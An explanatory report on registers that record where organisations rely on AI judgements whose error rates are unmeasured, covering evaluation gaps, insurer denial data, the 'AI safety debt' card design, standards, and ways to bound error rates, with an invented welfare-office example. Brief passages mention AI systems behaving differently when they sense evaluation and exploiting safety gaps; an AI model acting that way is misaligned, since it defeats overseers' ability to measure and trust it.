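# Registers of unassessed AI judgement: what to record, how to estimate exposure, and how to close the gaps

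## What an unassessed AI judgement is and why organisations have them

A register of unassessed AI judgement is an up-to-date list of where an organisation relies on an AI system's decisions without knowing how often they are wrong. For each entry, the organisation estimates how much harm could build up while the error rate is unknown, names an owner, and records what the owner will do about it and by when. Published designs exist, including one called "AI safety debt". No known study compares organisations that keep a register with those that don't, so the case for keeping one rests on indirect evidence.

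### What counts as an AI judgement

An AI judgement is an output of an AI system that settles a decision about a person, a case or another system, or is a main basis for one. If an insurer's software refuses a claim and the refusal letter goes out, the refusal is an AI judgement. If an employer's software ranks 400 applicants and the recruiter reads only the top 20, the ranking has settled the matter for the other 380, even if nobody at the firm would say a machine rejected them. Developers also often have one language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text) grade another model's answers for helpfulness or toxicity, which human raters used to do. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe how such grades then decide which answers a company shows or suppresses.

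Most of the disputes are about the words "main basis". American federal guidance used a similar test. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) recount in *The Law of Evaluation* that a 2024 memo from the White House budget office put extra duties on systems whose output was a principal basis for decisions about safety or about individual interests such as benefits. But the organisation and the people affected may disagree about whether a system meets the test. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, faces a class action over nH Predict, a program for evaluating claims for care after a hospital stay. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer used the program to refuse claims without human review. The company denies that the algorithm makes coverage decisions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth’s $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors*. A federal court has since ordered the insurer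 to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether it was "designed to supplant physician decision-making", as National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports. An organisation can establish a system's role much more easily than outsiders, who in this case needed a lawsuit to investigate it, and must do so before it can write a register entry.

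An AI judgement is unassessed when nobody has measured its error rate in the setting where the organisation uses it. The term does not imply poor quality, and an unassessed system may well be better than the clerks it replaced.

The evaluation gap is the difference between the evidence an organisation has about an AI judgement and the evidence it needs to justify relying on that judgement. The size of the gap depends on the stakes. A week's trial may be enough for software that sorts incoming post by department, but far too little for software that refuses disability payments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase more narrowly, to mean that test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, follows this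 usage. Poor prediction is one source of the wider gap, but an organisation can also have a large gap because it never ran the good tests that were available.

### Never tested, tested elsewhere, tested here

Ask whether anyone has tested a system and the answer is often yes, which settles very little.

Some systems have never been tested, meaning that nobody has compared their outputs with correct answers for the task. A pilot can disguise this, because people become familiar with a tool by using it even if nobody measures its error rate. Ho and colleagues mention a leading American law firm whose lawyers tried out a custom AI assistant for more than a year, according to public accounts without rigorously measuring its effect on productivity or the firm's results.

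Other systems come with a figure that was measured elsewhere or on an earlier version. This is usually a benchmark score, which is the result on a fixed set of questions with known answers. Ho and colleagues list the ways such scores mislead: the test leaves out how real users behave, the model may have seen the questions in training, and the task may only resemble the real one (for example, the bar exam standing in for legal reasoning). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that some systems may behave differently when they recognise that they are being evaluated. It recommends that every evaluation report state the system version, the environment, the task and the criteria for success. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether the result applies in another setting.

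A model's record can be very different in a new place even if its behaviour stays exactly the same. Suppose a model refuses 10% of valid claims and approves 10% of invalid ones wherever it is used, so its vendor could correctly call it "90% accurate" in any office. In an office where half of all claims are valid, one refusal in ten is wrong. In an office where nine claims in ten are valid, half of its refusals are wrong, because out of 1,000 claims it refuses 90 of the 900 valid ones and 90 of the 100 invalid ones.

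In this report, a system counts as tested, with a known error rate, only when someone has compared the current version's outputs on a sample of the organisation's own recent cases with reference answers. A reference answer is the answer the checker treats as correct, such as a later outcome or an expert panel's decision. The error rate is still an estimate, with a margin of error, and wrong refusals need counting separately from wrong approvals because they harm different people. Most organisations don't know their error rate, and even a low one would not prove that the system does any good. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, distinguish whether outputs are accurate from what happens when people act on them, and Ho and colleagues point out that answering the second question takes a control group.

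### Where the gaps come from

An organisation may learn the correct answer late, or its own decision may prevent it from ever learning it. A firm never finds out how an applicant it rejected would have done in the job. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, treat this as the problem of selective labels, in which past decisions leave the true outcome unknown for some cases. The standard corrections for skewed samples often can't fix this.

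Refused insurance claims can go almost entirely unchecked, because the nearest thing to a correct answer is the result of an appeal, and patients may appeal very few refusals. According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), insurers on the American federal marketplace refused about 85 million in-network claims in 2024. Patients appealed roughly 263,000 of those, or 0.3%, and the insurers upheld 66% of the refusals appealed. The inspector general of the US health department found nearly the reverse in HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities under private Medicare plans. According to a summary by PALTmed (2026), a professional association in long-term care, enrollees and providers appealed 18% of those refusals, and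 the insurers reversed 95% of the ones appealed.

The insurers look mostly right in the marketplace record and almost always wrong in the nursing-facility record, but neither record covers the people who never appealed. If every reversal counts as an error and every upheld refusal as correct, the share of wrong refusals could lie anywhere between 17% and 99% in the nursing-facility data, and between 0.1% and 99.8% in the marketplace data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) narrows ranges to single figures only by assuming, among other things, that cases with a known outcome resemble the rest once the recorded facts match. That assumption is hard to accept for appeals, since the people who file them presumably have stronger cases or more persistence than average.

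Both datasets also mix human decisions with whatever software contributed. The inspector general did single out naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict. According to the hospital association AHA, naviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests and refused 14% of them, against 11% when insurers handled requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals that were appealed. That last figure excludes refusals nobody appealed and reflects the contractor's whole process, including its staff, so it should not be read as the algorithm's error rate.

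Sometimes an answer is available but experts disagree about it. For example, one reader may find an online comment toxic while another finds it merely rude. To validate an AI judge, evaluators normally have several people rate each item, combine the ratings into one "gold label", and count how often the judge agrees with it. A rater who thinks that both yes and no are defensible still has to pick one, so the data doesn't record the doubt. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial language models rate toxicity on a public set of comments. The model that looked best by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they picked after allowing for the ambiguity. The size of the effect may differ elsewhere, because this was a single task and toxicity is an unusually contested label, but the same mechanism probably applies to other tasks.

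The recorded answer may also measure the wrong thing. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses cases where the outcome in the data is only a proxy for what the decision-maker cares about, including earlier work by Obermeyer and colleagues in which a poor choice of label introduced racial disparities in access to health resources. Past decisions are a convenient proxy for insurers because each insurer has millions of them. Michelle Mello, co-author of a Stanford study of insurers' use of AI, warned in KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* that a model trained on a bad human system could replicate it. Past decisions would also make a poor reference answer, because a model that matched 98% of past refusals might have learned the old mistakes.

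Tests also go out of date. Suppose a bank tests its complaint-sorting model on 500 emails in March. In June the vendor swaps in a newer model, and in September the bank starts feeding it phone transcripts as well. By October the March result no longer describes the system in use, because both the model and its inputs have changed. Evidence expiry is the point at which a change of model, prompt, data or use makes an earlier evaluation unreliable. The newer model may be better, but the bank can't tell without a new test.

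The vendor may also hold the test results, or forbid the customer to run tests. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school, with its own experts in AI governance, that was about to license a generative AI platform when someone noticed a clause barring any "test or review" of it. The school got the clause, which may have been only boilerplate, removed in last-minute negotiations. A buyer with less legal expertise might well have signed. US federal agencies must keep such terms out of their contracts, but people outside an agency can still be unable to get information about its AI systems. In March 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued the US Medicare agency for records on the safeguards and real-world performance of WISeR, a pilot in six states that uses AI to help review requests for certain treatments. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* reports the suit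 and the agency's position that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay.

Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. Even full disclosure would usually move a customer only from "never tested" to "tested elsewhere", because developers test their models in general, while a customer needs to know how a model performs on the customer's own cases.

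Organisations also leave gaps that they could close, surely in part because savings and speed are easier to count than mistakes. UnitedHealth's executives report a two-to-one return on AI, and the company expects to cut operating costs by almost $1 billion this year, largely through the technology. The US Social Security Administration set a target of 215 days for processing an initial disability claim and stressed automation as the way to meet it. Ho and colleagues found that its performance plan contained little on how to measure the accuracy of the automated steps.

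### How the register differs from other records

Organisations already keep many lists, and a manager could reasonably ask why they need another. The reason depends on which question each list is used to answer.

| Record | Question it is for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which AI systems are in use, and for what? | Whether anyone has measured their errors |
| Incident log | What has gone wrong so far? | Errors that nobody noticed |
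| Impact assessment | What benefits and harms does the organisation expect from this system? | How the system performs once in use |
| General risk register | What could go wrong across the organisation, how likely is it, and how bad? | That a likelihood may be a guess |
| Register of unassessed AI judgement | Where does the organisation rely on AI judgements without enough evidence, who is exposed meanwhile, and who will close the gap by when? | AI uses that nobody has declared |

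The Social Security case shows how a register differs from an inventory. The agency's 2023 inventory of AI uses listed a machine-learning tool for identifying high-risk claims, but did not record how often the tool was wrong.

An incident log is weakest where a register matters most. If claimants rarely appeal and nobody samples the decisions, the log stays empty however many errors there are, and an empty log looks like good news. Ho and colleagues place impact assessments typically before development, so an organisation can complete one conscientiously before the system has decided a single case. Entries in a general risk register need a likelihood, which is unknown for an unassessed judgement. If somebody enters "medium", the register no longer shows that the likelihood is unknown.

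The records overlap, and an organisation can keep its register as a few extra columns in the inventory, as long as the missing evidence has its own entry with an owner and a date.

### An invented example: the welfare office

A welfare office lets a language model decide 40,000 hardship claims a year. A wrong refusal costs the claimant 1,500 euros on average. Nobody has checked any of the decisions, and the model has had two updates since launch.

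## Proposed designs for the record

The welfare office could write down what it knows about its gap in a minute: 40,000 claims a year, 1,500 euros lost per wrong refusal, no checks. But that note would be of little use, because a new manager who found it six months later wouldn't know which version of the model it referred to, what the office had assumed when it switched the model on, or who was responsible for testing that assumption.

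The closest published design for a fuller record comes from work on the safety of advanced AI systems. Wallich and Douglas (2026) propose a register of "debt cards" in *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, a position paper written for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They argue for the design but report no trial of it, so the paper offers no evidence that organisations with debt cards close gaps sooner or harm fewer people.

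### AI safety debt

Software engineers have long used the term "technical debt" for work they put off. A team that skips writing automated tests can release its program a week early, but someone will have to spend that week, the principal, writing the tests later. Until the tests are written, every change to the program takes longer because programmers have to check by hand what the tests would have checked, and those extra hours are the interest.

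Wallich and Douglas define AI safety debt as the cost of bringing a system's safety measures up to the standard it needs, counting every shortfall that has built up. That cost corresponds to the principal, and interest is what delay adds to it. For example, a company that builds five products on an untested model may have to rework all five if the model later fails a test. Exposure is the harm that could happen before the gap is closed. It needs its own estimate, because a gap that costs little to close can still put thousands of people at risk.

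The paper gives four reasons why this debt is harder to manage than software debt: capabilities and contexts change unpredictably, closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem, the harm falls largely on third parties, and adversaries or the AI systems themselves may exploit the gap. Unpredictable change and harm to third parties are easily found in ordinary AI judgements too. Exploitation is a problem in some cases, since job applicants can learn which phrases push a CV up a ranking. But closing a gap often doesn't require new science. To find out how often a model wrongly refuses hardship payments, for example, an office mostly needs caseworkers with time to reread files.

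The third reason also makes the debt metaphor less apt. A borrower normally pays the interest, but an office that never checks its refusals saves money while claimants suffer from any wrong ones. *AI Debt* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a similar shift in professional work, in which people who produce AI-written material without checking it leave judges, teachers and reviewers to correct or reject it. If other people bear the consequences, the word "debt" may mislead a manager into picturing a loan that the organisation can repay when convenient.

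*On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) uses the word "debt" more widely. It sorts debts by type, including bias that developers introduce through their design choices, neglect of consent or privacy, and "overly simplified metrics" that fail to capture real-world performance. An unassessed judgement is closest to the overly simplified metrics, except that the organisation may have no metric at all. This classification can help engineers find a cause, but Wallich and Douglas's cards are more useful for a register because they connect the missing evidence to a decision.

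### The debt card

A debt card has six fields: the claim the organisation relies on, the evidence for it and the limits of that evidence, the trajectory, the exposure, the decision, and the trajectory review. Wallich and Douglas illustrate them with a chatbot that becomes an agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text). An invented online shop shows how the fields could work in such a case.

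The shop's chatbot answers questions about refunds, and staff pay the refunds. The shop relies on the claim that the chatbot describes the refund rules correctly. Its evidence is 1,000 test conversations, of which reviewers found mistakes in 12 (1.2%). The evidence field can also record the limits of the test: the reviewers wrote all the questions themselves, in English, and the chatbot could not pay anyone.

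The trajectory is how the system and its use are likely to change, and therefore how long the evidence will stay good. Suppose the shop plans to let the chatbot pay refunds itself from November. The 1.2% will then be a poor guide, even if the model stays the same, because customers will be able to get money by typing a false story. The test conversations didn't cover that because a false story would have earned customers nothing. The exposure will also change, since a wrong answer now means ten lost minutes and a second email for a customer, whereas a wrong payment or refusal will cost somebody money straight away.

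In the decision field, the shop enters what it will do about the gap, choosing from the paper's four options. At the trajectory review, it revisits its forecast. If the November launch has slipped, or the sales team has asked for the chatbot to cancel orders too, the shop needs to rewrite the earlier entries.

The two trajectory fields are probably the best part of the design. With an ordinary test report, the shop might discover in December that its evidence had stopped applying in November. With a card, it would have had to address the problem while planning the launch. However, the fields depend on somebody predicting what will change. The welfare office could have predicted that its vendor would update the model, but hardly what the updates would change.

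Wallich and Douglas expect the register to improve on existing governance approaches by gathering gaps from the bottom up, assessing in advance how evidence degrades, and treating uncertainty better. The card's fields make all three plausible, but only a trial could show whether busy staff would fill in the card honestly.

### What the standards require

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has recommended part of this since 2023 in its voluntary guidance for organisations that develop or use AI. Under Measure 1.1, an item in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), organisations should start by measuring their most significant AI risks, and should properly document the risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured". NIST's *Measure*, in the accompanying playbook, adds that they should justify a choice not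 to measure.

A card should include the reason evidence is missing, because an organisation that can't measure its errors needs a different remedy from one that won't. A firm that can't follow up the applicants it rejects may need a different way of checking, or may have to limit how much it relies on the ranking. The welfare office could measure its wrong refusals but hasn't. If both organisations write "not measured", a reader can't tell which of them could have measured its errors.

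Measure 3.2 deals with risks that are difficult to assess with current techniques or that have no metric yet. NIST asks only that organisations *consider* ways of tracking them, so an organisation could do that, track nothing and still claim to have followed the guidance. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is firmer, and includes tracking important risks that nobody can yet measure among its minimum expectations. Its guidance is mainly for developers of large general-purpose models. Measures 1.1 and 3.2 include no deadline for closing a gap and no estimate of who is exposed while it stays open.

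Measures 1.1 and 3.2 could change, because NIST was still revising the framework in August 2026. In July 2025 the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which appear in either measure. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a group of trade associations, including those for banking and software, urged the government to keep the framework's core structure and functions. An organisation that builds its register on the two measures should copy their wording into its own policy in case the numbering changes.

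ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, requires an organisation to determine what it needs to monitor and measure, and how (clause 9.1). Clause 6.1.2 covers assessing risks, and clause 6.1.3, on treating them, requires the organisation to justify any control it leaves out. This justification resembles the one in NIST's playbook, but it concerns missing controls. An organisation could have every control in place, including human review, and still not know how often its AI judgements are wrong.

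The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires a risk management system for "high-risk" AI (Article 9). This category includes software for screening job applicants and deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits. The provider, usually the developer, must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable, and test the system against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy. These duties don't apply yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, as National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

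Even then, Article 9 won't by itself produce a register of what remains unmeasured. The provider may also have tested the system on cases other than the user's own. An office that has a system built and runs it under its own name can itself be the provider, and it then carries the legal duty but may lack the information to meet it. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined this situation with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They turned Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist of questions for recruitment systems built on another company's language model. They point out that the builder of the recruitment system is responsible for compliance but depends on the model's developer for technical details it may not receive. They leave empirical evaluation of the checklist to future work, so it is also untested.

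Larger organisations also have to decide what to do with completed cards. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide open for comment until 7 December 2026, explains how technology risk registers can feed a risk profile for the whole enterprise. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the aim is to combine risks from different fields and express them in financial, mission and reputational terms that executives can compare.

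A summary of the cards helps executives decide where money should go, but whoever prepares it may be tempted to replace "unknown" with a number. The summary should keep any range given on a card and leave a blank where the card has no estimate.

### What a card for judgements must add

Wallich and Douglas write about frontier systems, the most capable AI models, and claims about their safety. An organisation that uses AI to decide claims or rank applicants makes thousands of separate judgements about individual people, so its record needs more fields.

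The record should first describe the decision that the AI judgement settles and its legal effect. An entry such as "Supports the benefits team" could mean that the model drafts a letter or that it refuses a claim. A better entry would state whether a refusal takes effect without anyone reading the file, and how the claimant can challenge it. Whether someone reads the file first can change which law applies, because EU data protection law restricts decisions with legal effects that are based solely on automated processing.

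The entry should next record how many judgements the AI makes in a given period and whom they affect. An annual total is useful, but a weekly figure makes the harm from delay easier to see. The entry should also distinguish the people harmed by wrong refusals from those harmed by wrong approvals.

The record should include the model version, because without it nobody can tell which system a test result describes. It should also include the version of the prompt, the organisation's standing instructions to the model, because changing a sentence in it can change decisions. If a vendor won't disclose when it changes the model, the organisation should record that as a limit of its evidence. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes draft templates for public documentation of AI systems, which NIST intends to pass to a standards body after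 further comment. Such templates may eventually help, but until vendors adopt something similar, buyers will have to ask for version details in their contracts.

The record should also state where the reference answers behind any accuracy figure came from. Suppose two insurers report that their models were right in 95% of the cases they checked. One compared the model's answers with the insurer's own past decisions, and the other compared them with the answers of a panel of doctors who hadn't seen the model's. The second figure deserves more trust, but a reader who sees only the percentages can't tell that.

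The field for the share of judgements that anyone has ever checked also has to include how the checkers picked the cases. If the welfare office reread 200 of its 40,000 claims, it would have checked only 0.5%. But if it picked those claims at random, they can reveal more about the whole than 2,000 appeals would, because claimants select which cases are appealed by complaining.

The last addition is an expiry date for the evidence. NIST suggests in its playbook that organisations document an appropriate interval for checking whether a system is still accurate. A fixed interval is easy to schedule, but a vendor may replace the model the day after a test. Each entry should therefore have a latest expiry date and a list of changes that would bring it forward. These can include unexpected changes, which the trajectory field doesn't cover.

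A register built around known risks needs other fields. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes a risk register for AI agents in which each entry links a part of the system to a way it can fail and a resulting hazard. The paper suggests keeping only risks supported by academic research or industry case studies. This is sensible for a reference list of things that can go wrong, because it keeps out far-fetched combinations.

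Applying the rule to individual systems would damage a register of unassessed judgement. "We have no evidence that this model makes mistakes" would become a reason to delete an entry, when the lack of evidence is the reason for having one. An organisation can use Khoo and colleagues' register for ideas about what to test for, and the register of unassessed judgement to check whether anyone there has done the testing.

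### The welfare office's record

The office's completed card could look like this. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim relied on | When the model refuses a hardship claim, the claimant hardly ever qualifies under the rules. |
| Decision and legal effect | The model grants or refuses a hardship payment. A refusal takes effect when the letter goes out, and no caseworker reads the file first. The claimant can object. |
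| Volume | 40,000 claims a year, or about 770 a week |
| People affected | People in financial hardship, who lose 1,500 euros on average through a wrong refusal. The public budget bears the cost of wrong approvals. |
| Model and prompt version | Third model version since launch, after two updates. The office keeps a copy of the current prompt with this card. |
| Evidence and its limits | None from the office's own cases, for any version |
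| Reason for the missing evidence | Nobody had the task of checking. The office knows of no technical obstacle. |
| Source of the reference answer | None yet. Proposed: two caseworkers decide each sampled claim separately without seeing the model's answer, and a third settles disagreements. |
| Share ever checked | 0% |
| Date of evidence expiry | No evidence to expire. A future result will lapse after 12 months, or earlier if the model, the prompt, the claim form or the hardship rules change. |
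| Trajectory | The vendor will probably update the model again, on a date the office doesn't control. |
| Exposure | |
| Owner | Head of hardship payments |
| Decision about the gap | Open until the office has estimated the exposure |
| Remediation plan | |
| Trajectory review | At the next model update, or in three months if none has happened |

The claim in the first row took the most thought. "The model is accurate" would be impossible to check without a definition of accuracy. "The model is as good as our caseworkers were" would be a fair standard, but the office never measured its caseworkers' errors either, so it would have to close two gaps to test one claim. The wording in the table covers only wrong refusals, and a complete register would need a second claim about wrong approvals. "Hardly ever" is still too loose, so the office must replace it with a number in the closure criterion,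 which belongs in the plan.

The caseworkers in the proposed check don't see the model's answer because it could influence theirs. If they saw it and usually agreed, the office wouldn't know whether the model was right or the caseworkers had gone along with it.

Much of the card records what is missing, and a manager may feel that it makes the office look bad. One person could fill it in within a day, without new research, by asking the payments team, the lawyers and the vendor. The office would then know that no technical obstacle prevents checking.

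### Objections to keeping one

Wallich and Douglas discuss four objections to their proposal, one of which is that an organisation should spend the money on better evaluations instead. Their point about open scientific problems partly answers this objection. If nobody knows how to test for something, a bigger testing budget won't close the gap soon, and someone has to keep track of it in the meantime.

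That answer is weak for the welfare office, which could start rereading files next week. Organisations are also getting more help with designing tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method for building evaluations around an organisation's own objectives. Cards also take staff time. If an organisation has 200 uses of AI and spends a day on each card, it uses 200 working days, in which the same staff could have checked 1,600 decisions at an hour per file and eight hours a day.

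The objection to long cards is valid for trivial uses. Software that sorts the post needs only two lines. But the organisation still needs some list to decide which 1,600 decisions to check. Without one, it may spend its testing budget on whichever system has the most enthusiastic manager.

Others would leave the matter to liability and insurance, on the grounds that organisations that have to pay for the harm they cause will find out how often their systems err. Liability law can make them pay for the harm to third parties that Wallich and Douglas stress, but only if somebody notices the harm, proves it and finds it worth suing over. Few claimants will go to court over 1,500 euros, and a claimant who believes the refusal was correct won't object. Patients on the American federal marketplace rarely appealed either. An insurer would also struggle to set a premium for the organisation's liability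 without a record of errors, though it could refuse cover until the organisation produces such a record.

Liability can even discourage organisations from keeping a register. A dated card on which a manager admits that nobody has checked 40,000 decisions would help a claimant's lawyer. Some organisations will therefore not write one, or will word it so carefully that it is useless. A legal rule that gave credit for recording and closing gaps would reduce this problem. Without such a rule, the organisations that face the most lawsuits are likely to be the least candid in a voluntary register.

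Another objection is that developers shouldn't fill in their own cards. The argument for letting them is that they know the system best, and a register built from the bottom up depends on people who can see the gaps. But they also have reasons to choose a claim that the existing evidence supports. The team that launched the welfare model could write "caseworkers find the tool helpful", attach a staff survey and report no gap. Combining such cards from every team wouldn't reveal the gaps they leave out.

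The proposal needs to add independent review. NIST calls in its playbook for regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, lists "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge" as a component of its framework for examining banks' use of AI. The welfare office could let the payments team draft the card and have an auditor approve the first row, because the choice of claim determines what counts as a gap. A small organisation without an independent auditor could have a caseworker from another department ask what the survey proves about refusals.

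The remaining objection is that tracking the gaps now is wasted effort because future AI will close them. AI systems have improved very quickly, and a later model may well be able to reread a year of files overnight. Wallich and Douglas's account of the debt gives two reasons to doubt the objection. Contexts and capabilities keep changing, so new gaps may open as old ones close, and AI systems may themselves exploit gaps. The second is a remote worry for benefit claims. A more ordinary difficulty is that the later model's verdicts would also be AI judgements, so someone would have to measure their error rate before relying on them.

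Waiting also doesn't help a claimant who needs the money for this month's rent. A better model in two years could at most identify people the office had wrongly refused, so that the office could pay them late. Even that would require the office to have kept each claim as the model received it, along with the answer and the model version. An office that is counting on future AI should start keeping those records now.

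## Estimating exposure when the error rate is unknown

The welfare office left the exposure field of its card blank because nobody knew how often the model was wrong. The office can still work out what is at stake at any error rate it cares to assume:

exposure per year = judgements per year × error rate × harm per error

With 40,000 claims a year and a loss of 1,500 euros per wrong refusal, each percentage point of error costs claimants 600,000 euros a year, or about 11,500 euros for each week the gap stays open. The error rate here is the number of wrong refusals as a share of all the model's decisions, so wrong approvals need a separate estimate.

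If the office has checked nothing, the error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the exposure anywhere from nothing to 60 million euros. A count of refusal letters lowers the upper limit. If the model refused 12,000 of the 40,000 claims, it wrongly refused at most 12,000 people, who could have lost at most 18 million euros. To narrow the range further, someone has to check whether the refusals were right.

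### What a clean run of checks rules out

If caseworkers reread 300 randomly chosen claims and find no wrong refusals, there may still be some among the claims they didn't reread. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) warned that surgeons had wrongly taken similar results to mean there was no risk. They looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the true risk could still have been 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100.

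Their method was the "rule of three", which they took from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If the true error rate is p, a randomly chosen decision has a chance of 1 − p of being free of error, and n such decisions have a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of all being free of error. The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% error bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

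(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n.

After 300 checks with no errors, the bound is therefore about 1%. Among 40,000 decisions, that still allows up to 400 wrong refusals, which would cost claimants 600,000 euros. The approximation is good even for small samples. For 20 checks it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%.

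The 95% confidence level is only a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact bound for any level of confidence. At 75% confidence, the same 300 clean checks give a bound of about 0.46%, or some 180 wrong refusals. A card has to state the confidence level, because otherwise a manager could halve the reported exposure by choosing a lower level, without anyone rereading another file.

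The rule also assumes that each check adds independent information. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* covers three trials where this was doubtful. None had recorded an adverse event related to the varnish, but many of the children had received it several times, and a child who tolerates one treatment may well tolerate the next. The researchers therefore calculated the bound for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1 between treatments of the same child.

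The office would have this problem if its 300 checks covered only 60 households with five claims each. With a correlation of 1 within each household, the 300 checks would provide as much information as 60 independent checks, and the bound would rise from 1% to 5%. With a correlation of 0.5, they would provide as much as 100, and the bound would be 3%. Drawing individual claims at random from the whole year avoids most of this problem.

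### The office's first audit

The office now does its audit, and the caseworkers find six wrong refusals among 300 randomly chosen claims. The best estimate of the error rate is 2%, which means 800 wrong refusals and a loss of 1.2 million euros a year.

Another sample of 300 files might have contained three errors or ten, so the estimate needs a range. The exact 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. There would be a 2.5% chance of finding six or more errors in 300 files if the true rate were 0.7%, and the same chance of finding six or fewer if it were 4.3%. Applied to a year's claims, this range gives roughly 300 to 1,700 wrong refusals, or 0.4 to 2.6 million euros.

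The office can use the upper end, 4.3%, as its error bound. This is slightly stricter than putting the whole 5% on one side, as the rule of three does, which would give a bound of 3.9%.

The denominator changes how serious the result sounds. If the model refused 12,000 claims, 800 wrong refusals are 2% of all decisions but almost 7% of refusals. For a person whose claim was refused, the chance that the refusal is wrong is therefore about one in fifteen.

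The audit took 600 hours, with two caseworkers per claim each spending an hour on the file. That total excludes the time a third caseworker spent settling disagreements. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many files.

If the office bases a decision on the highest estimate of the error rate, it can reach a reckless conclusion, even though the estimate seems cautious. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example. Smith's newborn daughter had tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three put the test's false-alarm rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that upper limit gave a 1.8% chance that the child was ill, about a third of the 5.3% given by the best estimate of the false-alarm rate, which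 also drew on expert opinion.

The office could make a similar mistake when choosing between the model and its caseworkers. Suppose an audit of the caseworkers' old decisions gives a best estimate of 3% for their error rate. If the office compares that with the model's upper bound of 4.3%, it will bring the caseworkers back, although the best estimate for the model is 2%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that mixing methods in this way leads to incoherent comparisons. The upper bound is useful for judging how high the error rate could be, but when the office compares two options, it should use the same kind of figure for both.

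Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from a prior, a distribution of plausible error rates based on what is already known. Their main example is a new contrast agent for X-rays. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. But an older agent was known to cause such reactions in 0.15% of patients. Starting from that figure, they put the expected risk at 0.022%, with 95% probability that it was below 0.11%.

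This argument is good when an older agent has a known record. The welfare office has no such record for its caseworkers, and the most likely substitute, a benchmark score from the vendor, was measured elsewhere. A supposedly neutral prior doesn't solve the problem either. Winkler and colleagues found that, for the same 167 patients, the upper limit ranged from almost zero to 1.8% depending on which of these priors they used. The card should therefore give the raw count, six in 300, along with the estimate and the interval. Anyone with a defensible prior can then apply it, and others can see what difference it made.

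### Why complaints and appeals can't replace random checks

A manager may want to measure error by counting successful objections, which arrive without anyone spending 600 hours on files, but this count can stay the same when errors increase. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 800 claimants in one year and 20% of them object successfully. The office corrects 160 decisions. The next year the model wrongly refuses 1,600 claimants, but a new refusal letter is harder to understand and only 10% of them object successfully. The office again corrects 160 decisions, although errors have doubled.

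American health insurance offers a rare chance to compare appeals with a random check. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2022) estimates that 13% of refused requests for advance approval had met Medicare's coverage rules. The estimate comes from a stratified random sample of 250 refusals by 15 of the largest private Medicare insurers during one week in June 2019. Coding experts reviewed the files, and physicians examined medical records for some of them. The study didn't single out AI, so the estimate can't show how software compares with staff.

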